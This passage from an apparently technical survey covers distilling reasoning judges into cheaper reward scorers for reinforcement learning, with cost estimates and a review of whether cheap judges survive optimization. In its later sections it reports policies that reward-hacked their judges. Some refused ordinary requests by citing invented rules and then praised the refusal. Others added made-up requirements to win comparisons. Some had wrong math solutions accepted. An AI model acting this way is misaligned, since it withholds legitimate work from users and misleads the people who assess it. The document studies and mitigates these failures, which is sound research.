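Li and colleagues got much better results by checking the groups with the fewest passes first, while keeping the same penalty and the same limit of a third of the passes. Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps, with about half as many strict checks as random selection needed. In a group of 16, a lone pass has an advantage of 3.75, while each of 12 passes has only 0.56, so a check has the most effect where passes are rare. The method failed when the limit was a tenth of the passes.

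Another option is to keep the sample random and increase the penalty to compensate for undetected cheating. In a second environment, based on arithmetic puzzles, this also nearly eliminated cheating. But accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with the targeted checks, because a few very large penalties made the updates noisy.

These results may not carry over fully to reasoning judges. The strict tests were reliable and took little compute, whereas a reasoning judge takes much more and makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. Quality scores also rarely divide into passes and failures. The closest equivalent would be to judge the responses that the low-compute scorer confidently ranks far above the rest of their group, since these have the largest advantages. Nobody seems to have tested this with a reasoning judge. Training the scorer on the judge's verdicts could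 also remove some of its confident errors.

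## How is a reasoning judge distilled into a cheaper scorer?

With routing, a developer keeps running the reasoning judge throughout reinforcement learning. Distillation moves most of that computation to the start. The judge (the teacher) grades a fixed set of examples, and a model that needs less compute (the student) learns to reproduce those grades. Only the student grades rollouts during reinforcement learning.

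### What the student copies

A judge produces more than a verdict, so the developer must choose which part of its output the student learns. In the table, p stands for the student's probabilities, q for the teacher's, and f for the score of a student that outputs a single number.

| What the student copies | Loss for one example | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The final label y | −log p(y) | How close the decision was |
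| The ranking of several responses | −log [e^f(better) / (e^f(better) + Σ e^f(worse))] | How far apart the responses are |
| The probability of each score s | Σ q(s) log [q(s) / p(s)] | The reasons for the score |
| The written reasoning | −Σ log p(next token) | Very little, but the student still has to write |

A student model trained to predict the judge's label, ranking or distribution can score a rollout without generating any reasoning. If the student is instead trained to reproduce the judge's reasoning, it saves compute only if it is smaller than the judge or generates less text.

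### Why a distribution carries more than a score

Suppose a teacher scores responses from 1 to 5. For response A, it gives a probability of 25% to a score of 3, 70% to a 4 and 5% to a 5. For response B, the probabilities are 5%, 70% and 25%. If the teacher outputs only its most likely score, both responses get a 4, but the average score is 3.8 for A and 4.2 for B.

A student trained only on the label 4 cannot learn this difference. If it gives the 4 a probability of 70%, its loss on response A is 0.36 whether its other probabilities are right or swapped. If it is trained on the whole distribution, its loss is 0 when all the probabilities are right and 0.32 when the others are swapped.

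The difference also affects what the policy learns. In a group of four rollouts, two like A and two like B, single scores give every rollout a 4, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. With averages, the advantages are −1 for the first two and +1 for the others. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this loss of information with a tie rate, the share of response pairs in a group that have identical rewards. In this group, the tie rate is 100% with single scores and 33% with averages.

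Finer scores are useful only if small differences between them reflect real differences in quality, since a gap of 0.4 caused by noise would produce the same advantages as a real one.

### Z-Reward

Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, distilled a judge of generated images in this way. Their procedure has four stages:

1. People score images from 1 to 5 in half points on each of four qualities: how well the image matches the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility.
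2. A teacher with 27 billion parameters learns to write out its reasoning and then give a probability to each score. Its training rewards it when its average score is close to the human score, and when the gap between two images for the same prompt is close to the human gap.
3. The trained teacher reasons about each image in the distillation set and produces a distribution.
4. A student with 9 billion parameters sees the same prompt and image but not the reasoning, and learns to output that distribution directly. The average of the distribution is its score.

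The teacher's distribution varies with the reasoning it writes. If the teacher reasons about the same image several times, the student's loss is lowest when the student outputs the average of the resulting distributions. A well-trained student can therefore approximate the average of many teacher judgments in a single token, without writing any reasoning and with less random error than a single teacher judgment.

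Jin and colleagues tested their models on pairs of images for the same prompt and measured how often each model preferred the image that people had scored higher. Clear pairs are those whose human scores differ by more than half a point.

| Model | Writes reasoning | All pairs | Clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher | yes | 89.6% | 98.9% |
| 9B student, copying the distribution | no | 88.6% | 98.0% |
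| 9B model trained the same way as the teacher | yes | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| 9B student, copying the reasoning | yes | 83.1% | 96.4% |
| 27B model trained only on human scores | no | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| 9B model trained only on human scores | no | 74.6% | 84.0% |

The 9B student beat a model three times its size that had learned to score directly from human labels, and it beat a 9B model trained that way by 14 points. However, the two 9B models' training scores differed in both source and form, because the student learned from the teacher's distributions and the other model learned from single human scores. Jin and colleagues did not report a student trained on the teacher's single scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from using distributions.

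Distillation added about one mistake per hundred pairs, both overall and on clear pairs. Because the teacher makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, the relative increase was larger on clear pairs, where the error rate rose from 1.15% to 1.99%. Mistakes on clear pairs matter more in training because they reward a response that is noticeably worse.

The 9B models that reasoned wrote about 750 tokens per score, while the student wrote one. If the teacher also writes 750 tokens and both models read 1,500, the earlier count gives 122 trillion operations per score for the teacher and 27 trillion for the student. Waiting time falls by a much larger factor. With the ideal A100 figures used earlier, one judgment run on its own would take the teacher about 20 seconds and the student less than 0.1 seconds.

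Jin and colleagues report that, in a minority of cases, the teacher's final score depended more on its direct training on human scores than on the reasoning it had just written. In those cases, the student copies a score that the reasoning did little to produce.

### Rankings and single scores

*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes "Judge-as-a-Reward", a ranking-based method used for recommendations on the shopping site Taobao. The policy suggests product tags and writes short explanations of why a product might suit a customer. The teacher is a judge made up of several evaluators. For an explanation, seven evaluators each assess one quality, such as relevance or timeliness, and a reviewer combines their results to grade the explanation as superior, average or bad. Grading one explanation therefore takes at least eight calls if each evaluator works separately.

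The student is a scalar reward model that starts with the judge's parameters and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It is no smaller than the judge, but it saves compute by making only one call and generating no text. It is trained with the ranking loss in the table above, which compares each superior response with all average and bad ones, and each average response with all bad ones.

This loss determines the order of the scores but does little to fix the distances between them. Suppose the student compares one superior, one average and one bad response. If the loss applies directly to the bounded scores, as the published formula indicates, it is lowest when the superior response gets 1, the average one about 0.66 and the bad one 0. With a second bad response, the loss is lowest when the average response also gets 1. The gap between grades therefore depends partly on how many responses of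 each grade the student compares at once, and the policy's advantages depend on that gap.

Training the student to rank responses still worked better than training it on each response separately. People rated 40.7% of the explanations superior when the reward came from the ranking-based student, versus 37.6% with the alternative. Ranking also raised the hit rate for product tags from 31.2% to 32.6%. The report gives no measured speed-up, and it does not compare these policies with one trained on the original judge, so the loss in quality is unknown. The judge itself agreed with people on whether an explanation was superior only about 70% of the time.

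In *Thinking with DistilQwen*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter reward models, each to predict a single score that a much larger teacher would give a policy's reasoning. One predicts how wordy the teacher would rate the reasoning, and the other how difficult to follow. Neither predicts whether the answer is good, which a separate accuracy reward covers.

The developer chooses an acceptable range for each score, and the reward falls as the score moves further outside it. If the range for wordiness is 0.4 to 0.7, a rollout that scores 0.5 gets no penalty, and one that scores 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.2 before weighting. A single number is enough for this purpose because small differences within the range don't affect the reward.

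With both models added to the usual rewards, a policy's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with only 30 problems, it rose from 13.3% to 20.0%, or from four correct answers to six. These results show that distilled scores can add useful information to an exact check, but they provide little evidence about whether such scores can replace a judge of essays or advice.

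### Copying the reasoning itself

The most direct way to copy reasoning is to train the student on text that the teacher wrote. But when the student later writes its own reasoning, it makes mistakes that never appeared in that text and has not learned how to continue from them. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write first. The teacher then reads the student's reasoning, and the training signal for each token is

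log (teacher's probability of the token) − log (student's probability of the token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gives it 10%, the signal is +1.39 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 5% and the student gives it 50%, the signal is −2.30. Every token gets its own signal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole judgment. The teacher doesn't generate any text, which makes its part of the work much faster.

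*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to combine three specialist judges, for mathematics, code and safety, into one. The combined judge's average score across benchmarks was 4.6% to 5.6% higher, in relative terms, than that of a single judge trained by reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once. The method made a general judge more accurate, but the combined judge is the same size as each specialist and still reasons, so a judgment takes about as much compute as before.

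In the image experiments by Jin and colleagues, a 9B student trained by on-policy distillation reached 83.1%, slightly below a 9B model that had learned to reason without a teacher. They suggest that the teacher can only correct reasoning the student writes, so a weak student rarely gets feedback on strong reasoning. Copying the distribution avoids this limit because the student doesn't need to reproduce the reasoning.

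Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, used written critiques for training but not for scoring. They trained a judge of edited images on two tasks at once: ranking pairs of images as people had, and writing critiques like those that GPT-5 had written for the same images. The combined loss is

0.3 × (ranking loss) + 0.7 × (critique loss)

When the model scores an image, it skips the critique and uses only a small output layer, so it is as fast as an ordinary scalar reward model. Adding critiques to the training raised accuracy on one benchmark from 79.2% with the ranking loss alone to 85.1%. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the critiques so they no longer matched the images, accuracy fell to 68.3%. Replacing the critiques with neutral descriptions of the images gave 82.3%, so about half of the improvement came from learning to describe the images and the rest from learning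 to assess them.

GPT-5 scored only 75.5% on this benchmark. A student can outscore the model that wrote its critiques if the preferences come from people, as they do here.

### Speed and accuracy on language tasks

In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the speed and accuracy of judges that compare two written responses. Their student keeps a series of intermediate steps but doesn't express them in words. In the training data, a teacher's written assessment averages 773 tokens. An encoder splits each assessment into spans of about eight tokens, where possible at the ends of sentences or criteria, and turns each span into one vector. The student learns to produce these vectors in sequence, followed by its verdict. Its loss combines the distribution loss on each vector with the label loss on the verdict.

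This cut the number of steps per judgment by a factor of about nine, from 582–721 to 64–79. The time for a complete set of judgments fell by a factor of only 6.1 to 7.0, because the student still has to process the same prompt.

Yuan and colleagues compared it with two other judges trained on the same examples, one that writes out its assessment and one that outputs only a verdict. All three use the same model with 8 billion parameters and receive a rubric written in advance. The table shows their average results over four test sets.

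| Judge | One judgment | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Writes its assessment | 67.4% | 72.1% |
| Uses vectors | 70.4% | 73.5% |
| Gives only a verdict | 69.8% | 71.8% |

With one judgment per pair, the verdict-only judge beat the one that wrote an assessment and came within a point of the one that used vectors. It also needed only two passes over the training data, compared with eighteen for the vector judge. Both intermediate steps helped on a set of difficult chat questions, where the scores were 67.2% with only a verdict, 69.8% with a written assessment and 70.5% with vectors. For many language tasks, a developer could reasonably start by training on verdicts alone and try a more complex method only if accuracy on hard cases is too low.

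The student can be a set of short programs instead of a language model. In *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 Python programs that score responses by measurable features, such as whether the text stays on topic or ends abruptly. Huang and colleagues kept fewer than 20 for each dataset and combined their votes. The programs averaged 78.1% across five sets of response pairs, about the same as a 13-billion-parameter language model, and judged 47 times as many pairs per second. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 85.7%.

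Huang and colleagues used 500 labelled examples per dataset to select and calibrate the programs, which accounts for part of their accuracy. The programs also miss anything in the teacher's judgment that such features don't capture, including whether most factual claims are true. Still, on RewardBench, a reward model trained on the programs' verdicts beat one trained on a commercial model's verdicts, and the API costs of labelling were about 50 times lower.

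None of these accuracy figures shows how well a student holds up once a policy is training against it.

### When distillation pays for itself

Distillation has a one-off cost, and each rollout graded by the student then saves a little. Let L be the number of examples the teacher labels, t the cost of each label, S the cost of training the student, and a and b the costs of grading one rollout with the teacher and the student. Distillation breaks even after

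(L × t + S) / (a − b)

rollouts. For a rough example, suppose a developer runs a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters. In the timings by Yuan and colleagues, a judge of this size used about 1.24 GPU-seconds per judgment when it wrote its assessment and 0.19 when it used vectors. An answer-only student should need no more than 0.19, so each rollout saves at least 1.05 GPU-seconds.

Liu, Yu and colleagues needed 80 to 160 GPU-hours to train an answer-only judge. Labelling the 35,612 examples in their training set would take about 12 more. Using the midpoint of 120 for training, the total is 132 GPU-hours. The student would save that much compute after scoring about 450,000 rollouts, or about 220 steps at 2,048 rollouts per step.

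Distillation pays off much sooner if the developer rents the teacher. At the prices given earlier, GPT-6 Sol costs 1.5 cents per judgment with reasoning, so labelling the same examples would cost $534. At $2 per GPU-hour, training the student would add $240, and each of its judgments would cost about a hundredth of a cent.

| | Developer runs the judge | Developer rents GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | 132 GPU-hours | $774 |
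| Saving per rollout | 1.05 GPU-seconds | 1.49 cents |
| Break-even point | 221 steps | 25 steps |
| Grading cost saved in 100 steps | 60 GPU-hours | $3,050 |
| Grading cost saved in 1,200 steps | 717 GPU-hours | $36,600 |

Compared with using the developer's own judge, a distilled student saves less than half the cost of distillation over a run of 100 steps, so a run that short doesn't recover the cost. Over 1,200 steps, it saves more than five times that cost, or 47 times if the alternative is renting Sol. A student that works for several runs saves more, because distillation is done once and only the grading recurs.

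The calculation leaves out the roughly 8 seconds per step when training pauses until the judge grades the last rollout. Over 1,200 steps, these pauses add up to 2.7 hours. If 32 GPUs are idle during them, a student that returns scores almost immediately saves another 85 GPU-hours.

The break-even estimate also assumes that the first attempt at training a student succeeds. If it takes three attempts, the break-even point for the developer's own judge rises from 221 steps to about 620. The developer benefits from the saved GPU-hours only if it can use fewer GPUs for grading or give the spare ones other work.

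The policy's answers also change during training, so the student may eventually need new labels. Each update to the student has to save at least as much compute as it used before the next one begins. For a developer who runs the judge, repeating the whole distillation process every 200 steps would use more compute than it saved. Updating the existing student with a smaller set of recent rollouts would use less compute, making more frequent updates practical.

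## Do cheaper judges hold up when a policy is trained against them?

A distilled judge can agree closely with its teacher on fixed answers and still fail in training, because each update moves the policy toward answers that the distilled judge overrates. Two studies from 2026 trained policies against answer-only and reasoning judges built on the same Qwen3 models. In one, the gold judge's scores kept rising only for policies trained against reasoning judges. In the other, training against answer-only judges usually produced the better policy.

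### Answer-only judges on general instructions

Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their gold judge. It reasoned at length about some 164,000 responses and scored each from 0 to 9. Answer-only judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score alone. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning along with its score, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

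1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where ŝ is the judge's score and s the gold judge's. A reply without a valid score earned −1. A judge that gives a 5 where the gold judge gave an 8 still earns 0.89, so the reward hardly separates good judgments from mediocre ones. The second stage mostly improved formatting, cutting the share of unusable replies from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The policies trained against these judges started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Every policy trained against an answer-only judge ended up overoptimized. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold-judge score and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Adding a divergence penalty did not help at any of the four strengths tried.

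Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving in gold score, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, also got worse late in training, but they peaked higher and declined less than those trained with the answer-only judge of the same size.

Liu and colleagues also tried two other ways to get the same benefit. They had the gold judge write a rubric for each instruction and gave these rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge during both training and grading. They also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without using the gold judge's reasoning. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

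| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Policies by the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B answer-only | 87.8 | overoptimized |
| 14B answer-only, with rubrics | 89.7 | overoptimized |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | overoptimized |
| 8B reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | overoptimized |
| 4B reasoning, copied from the gold judge first | 85.9 | kept improving |
| 8B reasoning, copied from the gold judge first | 89.3 | kept improving |

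A developer who chose a judge by agreement would have picked the answer-only judge with rubrics, which failed in training. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ in agreement by less than a point, but gold scores kept rising with only one of them.

A larger answer-only judge can need more compute than a smaller reasoning judge. With the token counts from the earlier worked example, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge needs 28 trillion operations per rollout and the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge needs 70 trillion. The reasoning judge still takes longer to return a verdict.

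### Longer reasoning, and what it rewarded

To see how much reasoning a judge needs, Liu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at its low, medium and high reasoning settings and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on the output of each. They kept only the low and medium examples on which the gold judge reached the same decision as at the high setting, which left about 125,000 low examples and 165,000 medium ones. The last two columns use the earlier estimates for an A100 processor and a 2,500-token input.

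| Setting | Average tokens written | Agreement | Operations per judgment | Time for one judgment on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | 41 trillion | 0.5 s |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 43 trillion | 1.7 s |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | 56 trillion | 8.0 s |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training scores sooner and overoptimized more severely. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5-7B, but on average they did not match those trained with the high-effort judge. Going from medium to high effort adds only 29% to the operations but makes each judgment take almost five times as long. Shortening the judge's reasoning saves time, but that reasoning mattered most in these runs.

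However, the high gold scores came from tricking the judge, not from better answers. Liu and colleagues read roughly a hundred outputs from the Llama policy and throughout them found the trick described earlier: a refusal based on an invented rule, followed by praise for the refusal. The gold judge accepted the invented rule as real, even though its prompt warned about answers written to manipulate the score. Several stronger versions of the warning did not help.

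The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1, but it scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. That policy added made-up requirements to the user's request and then met them, so GPT-4.1 marked down the other answer for ignoring them.

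A model that refuses to write an ordinary essay has become worse at its job, yet these runs show no overoptimization by the usual definition because the gold score never fell. The gold score stopped measuring quality at some point, and the late, sudden rise suggests that this happened when the policy found the strategy.

The way the judges were trained may explain why the gold judge failed too. An answer-only judge makes different mistakes from the gold judge, so an answer that exploits those mistakes often gets a low gold score. A judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning probably also learns its mistakes, so the policy can exploit both judges at once. If so, training scores and gold scores match closely partly because the two judges make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

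### The opposite ranking on short stories

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Angel Raychev, Nathan Lile and Rafael Rafailov studied judges of creative writing. Their gold judge was a Qwen3-32B model that gives its verdict without reasoning. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the higher-voted story in each pair as better, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used it to label about 22,000 more pairs, on which they trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to predict the labels directly, while reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching a verdict that matched the label.

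The policies trained with a method called online direct preference optimization (online DPO). At each step, the policy writes two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compares the two in both orders, and the trainer discards the pair if the verdicts cancel out. The loss for each remaining pair is

−log σ(β [d(winner) − d(loser)])

where d is the logarithm of a story's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under a frozen reference model. Lowering the loss makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model.

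At every size, reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on fixed pairs, but answer-only judges usually produced better policies when used in training. The gold judge compared stories from different policies and stages of training, and Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The table shows the Elo lead of the best policy trained with an answer-only judge over the best one trained with a reasoning judge of the same size.

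| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only at the peak | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

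Policies trained with answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the difference lies entirely above zero. Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. The average lead of the answer-only policies therefore grew from about 126 points at the peak to nearly 200 at the end.

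The intervals cover uncertainty in the gold judge's comparisons but not differences between training runs, and each setting has only one run per kind of judge. Ratings can also jump between neighboring measurements. In a separate comparison, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, a change as large as the average lead.

In a fit to all 16 runs, with each run scored by the average of its five best measurements, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, answer-only judges kept improving with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. It can therefore be worth using a judge larger than the policy it trains.

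Training a reasoning judge for longer did not always make it better for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues trained policies against several checkpoints of one 4-billion-parameter judge. The checkpoint from step 250, which had 79.2% accuracy on fixed pairs, produced a better policy than the one from step 300, which had 82.3%. Majority votes over 5 or 16 judgments modestly raised accuracy on fixed pairs, but the researchers did not use voting in policy training because of the extra compute, so its effect on overoptimization is unknown.

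As in the work of Liu and colleagues, high gold scores did not guarantee good writing. When the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best checkpoints. It chose the story from the answer-only side in 42 pairs, or about half. When the training judges had 4 billion parameters, it chose that side in 17 of 40 pairs, compared with about 27 implied by the gold ratings. When they had 14 billion, it did so in 25 of 40, compared with about 33. The sample is small and Qwen3-235B used different instructions, but the answer-only judge's advantage seems to depend considerably on which model does the grading.

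### Can both results be right?

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the ranking.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | general instructions | short stories |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning | Qwen3-32B, answer-only |
| Training of the reasoning judges | copying the gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning alone |
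| Judgments in the main runs | scores from 0 to 9 | comparisons of two stories |
| Policy training | GRPO, groups of eight | online DPO, two stories per prompt |
| Length of the runs | up to 1,200 steps | about 460 steps |

The most important difference is probably how the reasoning judges were trained. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct verdict regardless of the reasoning before it, so a judge can learn reasoning that suits the training pairs but fails on new kinds of answers. Raychev and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of their result. Liu and colleagues trained two reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and the policies trained with those judges also overoptimized. Only copying the gold judge's reasoning worked for them, but the gold judge for the stories wrote no reasoning to copy. Raychev and colleagues did train a judge on reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3-32B,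 but it reached only 64.7% accuracy on fixed pairs, compared with 83.2% with reinforcement learning.

On this reading, both studies suggest that written reasoning gives a judge little protection against a policy trained to satisfy it, unless the judge learned that reasoning from a good source. This is an inference from two different setups, since nobody has trained both kinds of reasoning judge on both tasks.

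It also explains only why the reasoning judges failed on stories, not why they did worse than answer-only judges. The gold judge was itself answer-only and may have favored answer-only students. Raychev and colleagues suggest that, on unfamiliar stories, trained judges may fall back on the preferences of the original Qwen3 models, which the gold judge and the answer-only judges might share. The story runs may also have been too short, since they had ended by step 700 and the large gains in the experiments by Liu and colleagues came only after that. Finally, judging short stories requires less reasoning than judging mathematics or code, where written reasoning helped most on fixed answers.

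Even if correct, the inference is a weak argument for spending more compute on a reasoning judge. The judges that succeeded by the gold judge's standard also taught a policy to refuse ordinary requests. Neither study shows that a reasoning judge trained a policy that people would prefer.

### Tests with other judges

An experiment with known correct answers supports the finding that larger judges take longer to exploit. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics with untuned answer-only judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions. The table shows the results for a policy with half a billion parameters, which began with 33% accuracy on new problems.

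| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and did less damage. But size is a poor guide across families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted between 47% and 89% of wrong solutions. These solutions were mostly fluent, ordinary attempts. In one, every step was right except the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

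None of these judges produced a detectable gain in accuracy. For the half-billion-parameter policy, the judges may not be the cause, because exact rewards for correct answers did not produce a detectable gain either. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by 5.4 points with exact rewards but did not improve with any of the judges. Wang did not test reasoning judges.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Both judges applied the same rubrics and had to write an explanation for each criterion before marking it as met or not. Every 25 steps, three frontier models from different companies graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts.

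Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at its last checkpoint.

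Writing a short explanation did not make the weaker judge hold up under training. The two judges differ in much more than their reasoning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The stronger judge did not solve the whole problem either, because judges without the rubric preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger judge. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, training lowered the medical policy's score by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one.

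Here gpt-oss-120b held up as a training judge, although Liu and colleagues found that a policy deceived it. The rubrics may have helped, or the runs may have been too short for the policy to learn to deceive the judge. A cheap judge can also be good enough on some tasks, as Plesner and colleagues found with Gemma 4 26B. A developer would therefore learn more about a judge from a trial run than from its size, its price or even whether it writes out its reasoning.

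### Checking with a stronger judge

A developer can watch for a cheaper judge failing during training by having a better "gold" judge grade a few answers from time to time. Yang, Guo and colleagues did this in the rubric experiments described earlier. They argue that a gold judge with a constant bias would still be useful, because the bias would shift all its scores by the same amount and so could not make them fall while the training score rises.

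These checks can be expensive. The medical test had 1,000 prompts and ran every 20 steps, which comes to 50 gold judgments per step. Since the gold judge cost 20 times as much per token, those 50 cost as much as 1,000 ordinary judgments. In a run that needs 2,048 ordinary judgments per step, the checks add 49% to the grading cost. Checking 100 prompts at the same interval would add 5%.

A sample of 100 prompts is large enough to detect only large declines reliably. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average is 3 points with 100 prompts and about 0.9 with 1,000. The smaller sample would easily reveal the 21.5-point fall in the science run, but the medical decline was only about 3 points, or roughly one standard error. Using the same prompts every time reduces the noise somewhat.

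The harder problem is that the stronger judge may share the weaker one's mistakes. Wang tested a Llama judge on wrong solutions that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge were hardly more likely than other wrong solutions to fool the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges also fooled it to some extent. This fits what happened to GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard. As the training judge gets better, its remaining errors may be ones that other models also make, which would make a second model less useful as a check.

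A person reading a few dozen answers at each check would have noticed the refusals immediately. A simple count of duplicate lines would have revealed the repeated opening line in the stories without any judge calls.

### Retraining the scorer during the run

Checks detect a failing scorer but don't repair it. A developer can also have the reasoning judge grade some of the policy's recent rollouts, then train the scorer on those grades. The scorer's training data then includes the kinds of answers the policy currently writes, including those that exploit the scorer.

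A small refresh would use little compute. If the judge grades 5,000 recent rollouts every 100 steps, at the 1.24 GPU-seconds per judgment used earlier, the grading takes 1.7 GPU-hours. Training on those 5,000 examples should take about 2.4 GPU-hours, since Liu and colleagues needed about 80 for one pass over 164,000 examples with an answer-only judge. The total of roughly 4 GPU-hours is 7% of the 60 that the student saves over those 100 steps. Nobody knows whether 5,000 examples would be enough.

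*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* describes a cycle in which the policy writes outputs, the multi-step judge grades them, the scalar student learns from the grades, and the student's scores train the policy further. The report calls this cycle self-reinforcing, but its published comparisons cover only different ways of training the student and do not compare a refreshed student with a frozen one.

Several groups have tried to update the reward model as the policy changes without using a better judge. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a mismatch between the answers the reward model learned from and those the policy now writes. Retraining after every policy update would take too much compute, so the method corrects the reward model periodically. It gives more weight to old examples that resemble the current policy's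 output and needs no new labels. Training with this method reached a higher final reward than training with the standard method, which stagnated. But reweighting cannot teach the reward model to recognize a trick that is absent from the old examples.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model learns from the policy's new answers at every step. It scores a group of answers, drops the ambiguous ones, and trains on the rest as good and bad examples. This needs no extra judge, but the labels come from the same model they are supposed to correct. If it confidently overrates a bad answer, that answer would become a good example and reinforce the mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, so that it can adapt as the policy changes. This may help it detect a change in the policy's behavior, but detecting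 a change doesn't establish whether it is good or bad.

These methods use scalar reward models. No published test appears to have retrained a low-compute scorer on a reasoning judge's verdicts during a run and compared the resulting policy with one trained on a frozen scorer. Such a test would also need a separate gold judge that plays no part in training, because the retrained scorer could inherit the reasoning judge's errors, as the judges trained by Liu and colleagues may have inherited their teacher's.

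### Stopping early

Of these remedies, only stopping the run before quality falls reduces compute. The table shows how much quality this could have recovered in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, by comparing each ordinary run's best gold score with its average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Medical, best | Medical, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
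| 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

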